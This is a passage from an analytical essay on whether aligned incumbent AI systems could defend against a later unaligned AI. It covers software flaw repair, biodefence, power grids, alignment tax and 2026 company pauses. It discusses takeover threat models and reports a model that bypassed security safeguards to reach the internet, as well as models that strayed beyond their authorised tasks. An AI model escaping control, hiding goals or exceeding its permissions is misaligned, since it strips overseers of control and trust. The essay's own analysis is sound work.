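If cheap, decisive attacks were easy to find, we would expect to see more of them in history. A reader reminded Tyre that Russia could choose how to attack Ukraine, yet Russia failed to take Kyiv in 2022 and was still fighting years later. A local advantage also seldom decides a war. German submarines, the reader's other example, did much less damage once the Allies began sending merchant ships in convoys. The war in Ukraine continued after Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers that Russia can't easily replace.

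Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that, in a war with AGI, competition forces armies to respond in ways that limit the chances for even a perfect intelligence to win easily. That is a strong reply to anyone who expects a newcomer to outmanoeuvre several armies at once. It is weaker if the attack is over before anyone can adapt, whereas the Allies had years to discover that convoys worked.

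Russia's war also fits Tyre's answer that aggressors usually want to conquer, not annihilate. Throughout the war, Russia has had enough nuclear weapons to destroy Ukraine, but it wants to control the country and has reason to fear the consequences of a nuclear attack. Tyre added that the wars we remember are a biased sample, because a war in which one side has an overwhelming advantage ends quickly or never starts.

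A local advantage can also become a general one. Someone who is unbeatable at hacking can steal money and use it to hire people for tasks that can't be done by hacking. But each step takes time and gives the incumbents another chance to notice, so this strategy works better for a newcomer that has gone undetected than for one already under attack.

Optimists also argue more broadly that the offence–defence balance rarely shifts for long, even when technology changes enormously. The share of the world's population killed in war each year has varied a great deal since 1400 but shows no clear long-run trend, despite the arrival of muskets, tanks and aircraft. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet criminals have not overrun the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, without any visible rise in biological attacks. One explanation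 is that most attackers are also defenders. A state that invents a better weapon soon has to protect itself against it, so it develops defences too.

Deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence. The First World War favoured defenders on the Western Front and was still among the deadliest wars ever, because governments kept sending men to attack trenches. The death rate depends heavily on how many losses a country will accept before it gives up. The internet's record is misleading too, because people put valuable things online only where they expect to be able to protect them. If attackers had had a greater advantage, there would have been less to steal. The explanation that attackers must also defend themselves doesn't apply to an AI that releases a disease, because the AI doesn't need protection from it.

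A temporary advantage may be all an attacker needs. Armies eventually found good answers to cavalry and cannon, but too late to help the Aztecs. Civilisation's long record of survival doesn't rule out much either, because people have been able to destroy it only since about the 1950s. If the risk since then had been 1% a year, which would probably end civilisation within a century, the chance of getting through 75 years would still have been 47%.

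The best evidence that the balance between attack and defence can move a long way comes from encryption, where it moved towards defence. During the Second World War, Allied mathematicians broke the German Enigma cipher and read a large share of the messages sent with it. Today, anyone can download free encryption software that no government is publicly known to be able to break, although a government may still get into the phone it runs on. Much of online commerce depends on a kind of encryption that hardly anyone had thought possible before the 1970s, and that exists because a few researchers went looking for it.

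## How far defences can be strengthened

Encryption favours defenders because a little extra effort from them creates far more work for an attacker. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, so ten more bits make the key 1,024 times as hard to guess. Aligned AI with a head start could look for similar advantages elsewhere, but they are probably easier to find in software than in medicine, power grids or nuclear weapons.

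### When more effort on both sides helps the defender

A system's attack surface is all the points at which someone can attack it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into covering that surface. One of their models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defenders haven't. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker searches hard enough to find A of them, and the defenders search hard enough to find and fix D. If the two sides search independently, the defenders miss a fraction (N − D)/N of whatever the attacker finds, so the attacker can expect to hold

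A × (N − D)/N

zero-days, as long as neither side runs out of flaws to find.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently and equally hard. If each finds ten, the attacker can expect nine zero-days, meaning flaws the defender has not found. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25, but if each finds 90, the number falls back to nine, and if each finds all 100, it is zero. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, because the two searches rarely turn up the same flaw. It helps the defender later, because a fixed program has only finitely many flaws and the defender eventually finds nearly all of them.

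The formula also gives the number of flaws an attacker has to find, on average, to get one that still works. That number is 2 if defenders have fixed 50% of the flaws, 20 if they have fixed 95%, and 1,000 if they have fixed 99.9%. Incumbents with a large lead in computing power could reach these higher levels of coverage, where each further gain steeply increases the work a newcomer must do.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. Some research on zero-days suggests that defenders rarely find the flaws attackers are using, and if so, modest spending on searches achieves little. If both sides search with similar AI tools, they will probably find more of the same flaws, which helps the defenders. The defenders' searches would hinder a newcomer less if it searched in an unusual way.

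The result doesn't hold for every kind of conflict. It requires that defenders can eventually cover every point of attack, and that full cover at a point stops an attack there. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that missile defence meets these conditions. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. Then 4% of the missiles get through. Ten missiles produce 0.4 hits on the ship on average, while a thousand produce 40, even though the ship has fired a hundred times as many interceptors. The ship can't keep adding interceptors per missile, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defensive drones might do better, since they can hover around a target and attack several enemies in turn.

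### Finding and repairing flaws with AI

The best public test of automated repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, and each completed task cost about $152.

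By the formula above, repairing 68% of the flaws roughly triples an attacker's work, which is useful but far from decisive. The seven systems achieved this together, so a defender using only one would probably do worse. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, but nobody knows how many such flaws they missed. Twelve were in code written in Java and six were in C, an older language that much of the world's basic software uses. According to the slides in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams repaired 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws.

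Newer models find software flaws much faster than people can deal with them. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Mythos Preview model to search their own software. In May, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that progress was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and repair them. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. He also disputed that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

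Whoever is right about the model, a flaw that someone has found but not repaired doesn't count towards D in the formula. A long list of such flaws is also dangerous, because a newcomer that stole it would not have to search for them. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised to shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the repairs installed.

Repairing a computer's flaws can also disable its services. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between teams of AI agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4. The teams had identical computers with security flaws, and 15 minutes to break into each other's computer while repairing their own. Defending agents fixed at least one flaw 54.3% of the time, while attacking agents broke in 28.3% of the time, a statistically significant difference. But the defenders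 often disabled services during repairs. They fixed a flaw and kept everything running only 23.9% of the time, and did both while also keeping the attackers out only 15.2% of the time. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

On the strictest measure, the data fit anything from a four-point advantage for the defenders to a 30-point advantage for the attackers, so the two sides may not have been equally good. The attackers got into only 13 of the 46 computers, so most of the computers survived whether or not anyone had repaired them. The matches were short, people sometimes had to redirect the agents, and much stronger models have appeared since. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches also work for the company that makes the software they tested. Their results are therefore better evidence about how to measure defence than about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

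### Whether software stays fixed

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assumed that nobody adds new flaws. But real programs change every week, and AI now writes much of the new code. Suppose developers add ten flaws to a system each month, and defenders repair half of all its flaws at the end of each month. The number of remaining flaws settles at ten. If better tools let the defenders repair 90%, it settles at about one. But if developers also use AI to write ten times as much code of the same quality, the number rises to about 11, which cancels the gain from the better tools.

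Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, expect AI reviewers to reduce the number of flaws per line of new code, which would favour defenders in the long run. They take no position on whether this will outweigh the increase in the amount of code. They note that most of the code in use already exists, and that AI is much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code.

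Preventing flaws may therefore be worth more than finding them. In C and C++, a mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't access, and attackers have exploited such mistakes for decades. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of them. As Google wrote more of its new Android code in such languages, the share of Android's security flaws that came from memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google hadn't rewritten most of the old code, but people had kept finding flaws in it and had added few new ones, much as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

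A memory-safe language doesn't prevent other kinds of mistakes. For example, a website written in one could still show a customer's bill to anyone who changes one digit in the page's address, because the program would be doing what its developer wrote.

### What a mathematical proof leaves uncovered

Formal verification can rule out flaws that a search might miss. Someone writes a specification, an exact description of what a program should do, and then proves mathematically that the code always meets it. A correct proof excludes every flaw of the kinds the specification covers.

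The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers completed a proof in 2009. DARPA later paid for a version of an unmanned helicopter that used it. Professional hackers who were given access to one part of the helicopter's computer couldn't reach the flight controls from there. But seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a proof of the 54 million lines of code in the AI Cyber Challenge would take more than 120,000 person-years.

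AI could greatly reduce the work of proving that software meets its specification. The incumbents wouldn't need to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a short, well-tested program can check each step. This partly answers the objection, raised against Barak and Edelman, that an AI used to secure software might have hidden goals. Such an AI couldn't get a false proof past the checker, but it could still write a specification with a gap in it, so people would have to read the specifications carefully.

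The flaws found in verified programs, which are mathematically proven to meet a specification, have tended to be outside the proven code. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah fed random programs to 11 compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, and found errors in all of them. The errors in CompCert, the compiler with a proof, were in parts that the proof didn't cover. A 2017 study found 16 flaws in three verified systems, all in the specifications, the verification tools or the unverified code around the proven parts.

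A proof also assumes that the hardware works as its manual describes. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in most modern processors that let one program read another's private data. Even programs that met their specifications exactly were vulnerable.

A proof also does not cover the people who have legitimate access. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) describes "Jia Tan", a volunteer who in 2024 tried to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils, a tool included in several versions of Linux. Whoever used that name had spent about two years earning the other volunteers' trust. A Microsoft engineer noticed the backdoor only because logging in had become about half a second slower. A late unaligned AI could pose as thousands of such volunteers at once. A proof that covered the whole tool, including how it is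 built and distributed, might have exposed the backdoor, but few projects have such a proof.

### Organisations that are slow to defend themselves

Murphy and Stone argue that the usual debate about offence and defence concerns a few well-equipped companies. They call the rest "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install security updates late. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In 2017, two months after Microsoft released a fix, the WannaCry attack locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and cost more than $4 billion. In the same year, attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax through one forgotten web application. Auditors had already told the company to automate its updates and list all its machines.

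Such neglect has often been a reasonable gamble, because skilled attackers are scarce and most small firms aren't worth their time. If AI makes an attack nearly free, every vulnerable firm becomes worth attacking. Firms also tend to spend on security after an attack rather than before, and much of the damage falls on their customers. Murphy and Stone expect a shortage of security staff if many firms try to catch up at once.

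Repairs can even put slow organisations in more danger, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. One of the two men used Claude Sonnet 3.5, the public description of each flaw and the program's edit history to work out attacks on several serious flaws within hours. When a project like Glasswing produces a repair, attackers will therefore probably be able to exploit the flaw before a badly run hospital installs the repair. Some organisations have no repair to install. After the Heartbleed flaw was discovered in 2014, the owners of many industrial control systems had to wait weeks for the manufacturers to update their products, and if a manufacturer had gone out of business, the update never came.

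Incumbents could install software fixes for everyone, remotely and automatically. This would help organisations that are slow to install fixes more than better bug-finding would, but it would also make the update system a target. In 2020 hackers hid a backdoor in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it.

### Early access for defenders

AI companies have begun to give defenders their strongest hacking models before anyone else. OpenAI launched one such programme, Daybreak, in May 2026. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI reserved its most capable version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised work under controlled conditions. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers of access for approved defenders and a newer model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*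 (2026) reported that ordinary models had been refusing many legitimate requests from defenders because the companies had trained them not to help hackers.

Access rules have to separate defenders from attackers. Strict rules may exclude the small hospitals that most need help, while loose ones could admit a newcomer posing as a security firm. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's view that it shouldn't "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which suggests OpenAI would rather accept a greater risk of impostors.

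OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how the company is building its models into security products that organisations already use, so a hospital could benefit without applying for anything or hiring an expert. This seems the most promising answer to Murphy and Stone, though somebody at the hospital still has to approve a repair that might stop a scanner working.

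### Protection against disease

A virus has only a few ways into the human body, so defenders have less to protect than the variety of possible viruses suggests.

Early detection gives the other protections time to work. For example, laboratories can read the genetic material in sewage and look for sequences that are becoming more common. If the number of infections doubles every three days, noticing the disease at 1,000 infections instead of 100,000 gains about 20 days. The gain is smaller if the disease starts in many places at once, and a warning only helps if governments act on it.

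Filters, ventilation and certain ultraviolet lamps can remove or disable airborne viruses indoors. Cleaning a room's air ten times an hour instead of once cuts the amount of virus in it about tenfold. In the usual model, someone who breathes in a dose d has a probability 1 − e^(−d) of infection, so reducing a visitor's dose from 1 to 0.1 lowers the chance of infection from 63% to about 10%. If each patient would otherwise infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once protections prevent more than two-thirds of infections. For a disease as contagious as measles, they would have to prevent well over 90%. Clean air protects much less against a cough at close range, and not at all against contaminated food or insect bites.

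Protective equipment is cheap enough to stockpile. A reusable rubber mask with replaceable filters costs roughly $30, and American workplace rules rate a well-fitting one as cutting the contaminants the wearer breathes in to a tenth. Masks for a billion essential workers would cost about $30 billion, or 0.03% of annual world output. But people have to put them on before they are exposed, and they take them off to eat and sleep. Masks are therefore better at keeping power stations and hospitals staffed than at ending an epidemic.

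Vaccines can end an epidemic, but they come late. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators authorised it in December after trials. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time to 100 days. In 100 days, a disease that doubles every three days would double 33 times, enough to turn one infection into more than eight billion. If clean air and masks lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, infections would grow only 32-fold in the same period. Even a very fast vaccine needs other protections to hold the disease back first, and some diseases may never have a vaccine, as with HIV, for which researchers have been trying to make one for about 40 years.

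These measures protect people but not the crops and animals they eat. They may also make some governments more willing to use biological weapons. In an essay on the blog The Course Correct, a hypothetical state has secretly stockpiled a plague but doesn't dare use it, because the disease would spread back to its own people. A neighbour then builds walls along its borders to keep out armies, and the walls would also keep the plague inside the neighbour's territory. A government that had fitted filters in all its buildings might similarly lose its fear of using its own weapons. This danger comes from the incumbents' principals, since a late unaligned AI was never deterred by the risk of infection.

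### Power grids and nuclear weapons

Software companies can send a fix to a million computers overnight, but replacing a large power transformer takes a crane, a special lorry and a new transformer, which utilities often wait two to four years to receive. Many transformers stay in service for about 40 years. Automated factories might shorten the wait, but not to a few months while most of the grid still needs new transformers.

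Some of the best protections don't require replacing much. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 people in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. In 2007, researchers in Idaho wrecked a large generator by sending remote commands that disconnected and reconnected it out of step with the grid. A simple device that physically prevents this works as well against a superintelligence as against an amateur hacker, because no message can change it.

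Handing the grid over to aligned AI could weaken this kind of protection. If AI runs every substation well for 20 years, few engineers will remember how to do it by hand, and companies will see little reason to keep the manual switches. If Premise 2 holds, the incumbents gain power, but their failures become harder to survive unless people pay for a backup they hardly ever use.

No defence lets a city withstand a nuclear weapon, so better protection means keeping the materials scarce and making a mistaken launch harder. The scarcity of uranium already helps, but enforcing limits on nuclear materials has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

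Only nine governments would have to change how they launch nuclear weapons. The equipment changes slowly (the United States first deployed its current land-based missiles in 1970), but a government could decide tomorrow not to launch on a warning alone. If some of its weapons are on submarines that would survive a first strike, it can wait until it is sure that it has been attacked. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but an AI could still deceive those people. Waiting protects against a false warning, because the government would see that no bombs had arrived. Governments have resisted waiting mainly because they fear losing their land-based missiles, and none can easily check that a rival has changed its procedures.

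### The time defenders have

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have to prepare, from when people can clearly foresee that AI will soon have a dangerous ability to when bad actors can easily get it. She argued that trying to stop such abilities from spreading forever would become ever more intrusive and less effective. She compared this to trying to control bombs that need less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had similarly urged governments to reduce the harm from abilities that have already spread, because controlling who develops AI gets harder as the number of developers grows.

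If defenders started only when the best AI systems gained a dangerous ability, they would have just the frontier lag of four to seven months to prepare. That is enough time to repair much software, but a slow organisation could take most of it to fix a single flaw. Equifax left one open for about five months. A new vaccine took 11 months at emergency speed, and rebuilding power grids or cleaning the air in most buildings would take years.

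Toner's buffer can be much longer than the lag, since a forecast made two years ahead would turn a six-month lag into two and a half years of preparation. She wanted companies to improve such forecasts and to keep new models private for a while. She also suggested checking who orders custom DNA, storing protective equipment and developing drugs that work against many viruses, though she stressed that she is not an expert in biology. By her account, the buffer for AI that helps novices make known disease agents had already begun.

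Preparation of this kind also has to keep pace with AI. If a new generation of hacking systems arrives every four months and an organisation takes a year to respond to each, it will always be three generations behind. Patches and most vaccines counter particular threats, so defenders have to keep making new ones. An air filter, a hand-operated switch or a correct security proof keeps working as attackers get cleverer, unless they find a way round it. Incumbents with a few years' head start should probably use more of it to build protections like these, even where patches look cheaper, because nobody can build them quickly later.

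Toner warned that the buffers could be too short if AI advanced very fast or if several threats arrived at once. She also limited her argument to people who misuse AI, and was much less hopeful about adapting to machines more capable than humans. Her argument fits a late unaligned AI of ordinary ability fairly well, because the incumbents would have seen the same abilities in their own systems months or years earlier. If it had an ability that no earlier system had shown, there would be no buffer.

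## What restraint costs the incumbents

Building defences takes time, and so does checking that the AI systems building them can be trusted. The developers of a later AI can skip that check. If caution slows the incumbents enough, the practices that keep them aligned will use up their head start, and meeting premise 1 will undermine premise 3.

The alignment tax is whatever a builder gives up by making a system aligned instead of unaligned. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. Nobody would have a reason to release an unaligned system if the tax were zero, and careful builders would have nothing worth releasing if aligning a system took away all its abilities.

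Whether restraint loses the incumbents their lead depends largely on whether it delays them once or repeatedly. Suppose a careful and a careless builder start level, and each would normally finish a new generation of AI every six months. If the careful one stops once, for two months, to check its systems, it stays two months behind. If it needs two extra months for every generation, it falls another six months behind every two years. If the careful builder instead starts three years ahead, the single stop cuts its lead to two years and ten months, where it stays, while the repeated stops use up the whole lead in 12 years.

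Safety measures that take a tenth of a company's computing power could likewise set it back a little or a lot. If its computing power doubles every six months and a tenth of it is simply unavailable, the company is less than a month behind where it would otherwise be. But if the missing tenth would have earned the money for more chips, so that growth slows by a tenth, the company gets nine doublings in five years instead of ten and ends up with half the computing power it would otherwise have had. In the parity formula, a lower growth rate for the incumbents matters far more than a small cut in what they start with.

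Safety work mostly has to be done only once if its methods carry over from one generation of AI to the next. But if each new kind of AI needs new methods that nobody can work out beforehand, careful builders have to stop every time while others go ahead.

### What safety training does to ability

The clearest measurements concern safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, an open model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Before and after this training, they gave it three standard tests of mathematics and science, and 1,000 harmful questions that were not in the training set. Before the training, it averaged 63.4% on the standard tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of the harmful questions.

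In one version of the training, every refusal followed a short, fixed piece of reasoning. Harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but the average test score fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason at length. In the other version, the refusals followed long chains of reasoning. The test score fell only to 56.3%, but the model still answered 30.8% of the harmful questions. Either kind of training took at most 15 minutes on eight chips, so lost ability was almost the only sacrifice.

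The trade-off varied a good deal between models. On a second model, the training with long reasoning lowered the science test score by only one percentage point, but it reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model lost eight points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspected that training examples do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing.

These figures probably overstate how much performance a model has to lose to be aligned. Huang and colleagues used a simple method on fairly small models, and added the safety training only after the reasoning training was complete. They also measured refusals, which are only a small part of alignment. A model could refuse every harmful question and still pursue a goal its builders never intended, and preventing that could reduce performance by more or by less than teaching refusals does.

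Other researchers have found ways to reduce the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Merging models reduced the loss most, though the survey concludes that a slight loss remains even with the best methods. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists newer ideas, such as freezing the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning while the rest undergoes safety training.

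The survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training inevitably causes. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it more carefully, as the model's reasoning score after safety training minus its score before. Only a negative result counts as a tax, so this definition allows for safety training that leaves reasoning unchanged or improves it.

Alignment training sometimes improves a model. Training on safety examples with long reasoning raised some reasoning scores, their creators reported, although Huang and colleagues found the opposite. Stronger evidence came in 2022, when OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained to follow instructions to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Anthropic found in the same year that training models to be helpful and harmless made its small models worse at many tests but its larger ones better at some. Customers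 want an AI that does what they ask, so they will pay for much of this work. They are less likely to pay for proof that the AI has no hidden goals, because an AI that hid its goals successfully would seem to serve them just as well.

Another safety measure is to keep a model's reasoning readable, so that people or other AIs can check it for signs of trouble. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) followed small models as they trained on several kinds of task, and found that how well they did the tasks was only weakly related to how well their written reasoning revealed what they were doing. Better mathematics went with more readable reasoning in one model and less readable reasoning in another. A model trained only to follow instructions became highly readable but did substantially worse at its tasks. Companies therefore can't count on better models having readable reasoning, but they may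 not always have to sacrifice ability to get it.

*Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes building models from separate modules, which would make it easier to see where dangerous abilities lie. Based on experience with similar designs, it suggests that the loss of ability might be equivalent to only a few percentage points in cost. Running only some of the modules at a time might save enough to cover that. The paper does not measure these effects, and the modules that coordinate the others might acquire dangerous abilities themselves. But if the estimate is right and companies pay the cost only once, it would barely reduce the incumbents' lead.

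### Pauses and promises in 2026

AI companies provide a different kind of evidence, because in 2026 they had to decide how much of their lead to give up for safety. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the promise covered both development and deployment. Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

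Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation when it released the new version. It had put its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in place alone and at reasonable cost. It expected the safeguards for more capable models to be much harder to put in place, and thought some might be impossible for one company. It cited a RAND report that called the strictest standard for protecting a model's weights, meant to stop the world's best hackers, "currently not possible". If Anthropic is right, the alignment tax rises as AI improves, so it is more like the repeated cost than the single one.

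The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, the policy promises to delay as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also promises that if all of Anthropic's competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. A company with this policy gives up some of its lead to be cautious, and stops promising caution when the lead runs out. Incumbents that behaved this way would be most careful while newcomers were far behind, but would have the least obligation to stay careful once a careless rival had caught up.

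In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that many now expected the company to make some effort but nothing that would interfere much with its business. Events later in the year only partly fit that prediction.

In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. But OpenAI kept developing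 the series, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke through AISI's hardest simulated network in every attempt.

Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that spending more on preventing risks was no longer enough, and that the whole industry had to improve AI's abilities more slowly so that prevention could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and Elon Musk expressed support, while President Trump was sceptical. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed that a slowdown was needed.

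Amodei went further in a second essay on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him calling the delay "substantial", because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than six months to a year ahead of their Chinese rivals. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which recovers some of the lost time. It also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, began moving more than 100 other employees, and dealt with over 18,000 flaws in its systems.

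A six-week delay uses up about a third of the four months by which the best closed models led the best open ones earlier in the year. Yet a delay spent on guarding a model's weights may protect more of the lead than it uses up, because a thief who copied them would wipe out all four months. Considering only the lead, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a theft by about 35 percentage points. That is a large reduction for six weeks' work, but better security would also protect later models, while the company loses the six weeks only once. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) stressed that Anthropic was doing more than delaying. Moving researchers off capability work could set a company back further in the long run, because it slows that work for as long as they stay away.

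Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. If a company finished such a model every six months and couldn't start on the next one during the wait, each cycle would be about 8% longer. Amodei wants a law that imposes an initial wait of about 60 to 90 days on companies at the frontier, which would lengthen the cycle by a third to a half. These are upper limits, since researchers could still use older models in the meantime. Progress has also sped up by much more than these waits would slow it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping.

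Critics attacked the announcement from both sides. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or could check the new one. It added that Anthropic's October prospectus had listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors, and that the company had kept releasing products. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, though index funds also had to buy them that day. The post also mentions a possibly larger sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

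Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop, thought the delay was far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is nowhere near that long, he thought such a slowdown would probably require an agreement between states. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

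On the day Amodei's second essay came out, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a flexible limit on how much smarter than people an AI may be. Companies could exceed it only after proving that their safeguards work. A limit on ability is riskier for the incumbents than a delay, because a newcomer's builders might ignore it and pull ahead. A joint slowdown might also be illegal. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether competitors may agree on one, since a court could treat such an agreement as a cartel.

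### Defenders who have to obey the law

In *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Barten and Martin argue that an AI aligned with its owners' intentions would effectively have to stay within the law, because its owners would be liable for what it did. An unaligned newcomer could break into any server, hire people with stolen money, trick others into helping, and copy itself everywhere. Barten and Martin doubt that the public would tolerate a defensive AI that broke the law to keep up, and they think the backlash would grow with the AI's power.

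What a defensive AI is allowed to do depends on who operates it. A private security firm can protect its clients' computers but can do little beyond them. American law, for instance, generally forbids a company to break into someone else's computer, even if that computer is attacking it. The police have wider powers, but they usually have to wait until someone breaks the law, and their authority ends at the border. An army can act abroad, though a first strike on a data centre in another country could start a war. A secret service can do more if it keeps its operations secret.

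Barten and Martin point out that the newcomer's owner may also object. If a company discovers that its AI has escaped its control, it will probably ask for help. But another owner might not believe the AI is dangerous, or might want it to take over. Defenders could then act only if the AI broke the law and they had the authority to enforce it. Nobody would have the right to stop an AI that took over legally.

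An AI that never breaks the law is less of a worry because it has to gain power through trade, persuasion and investment. This is slow, so the incumbents have time to use their greater resources. Governments can also change the law before a newcomer appears. If running a very capable AI required a licence, an unlicensed newcomer would be illegal as soon as someone switched it on.

Waiting for approval can hurt defenders even when the law is clear. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through AISI's simulated network took just over five hours. If the defenders of a real network needed 50 countermeasures and a manager took ten minutes to approve each one, the approvals alone would take more than eight hours. People could authorise some responses in advance, such as disconnecting an infected machine, but then no one would review the AI's decisions before it acted, and it could disconnect a hospital by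 mistake.

Legal standing has advantages that Barten and Martin also recognise. A lawful AI may have money, staff, public trust and the help of the authorities, while a newcomer has to hide, and anyone who discovers what it is can refuse to deal with it. The law can also let defenders do things they otherwise couldn't. In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that hackers were breaking into companies' email servers. The next month, the FBI got a court's permission to enter hundreds of infected computers in the United States and delete the hackers' tools, without asking the owners first. A criminal gang could never have got that permission, but it wouldn't have had to wait for it either. Because of such delays, being lawful is a greater disadvantage in the first few hours of a conflict than in a long one, where its advantages are greatest.

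### Whether an obedient AI can plan far ahead

Wei Dai thought that obedience would put an aligned AI at a disadvantage even if no law restricted it. In the comments on Christiano's post about the strategy-stealing assumption, he argued that people make many mistakes about how to get what they ultimately want. An aligned AI that respects its user's short-term wishes will defer to those mistakes as well. An unaligned AI uses all its ability to plan for its own long-term goal, and it can exploit the user's errors.

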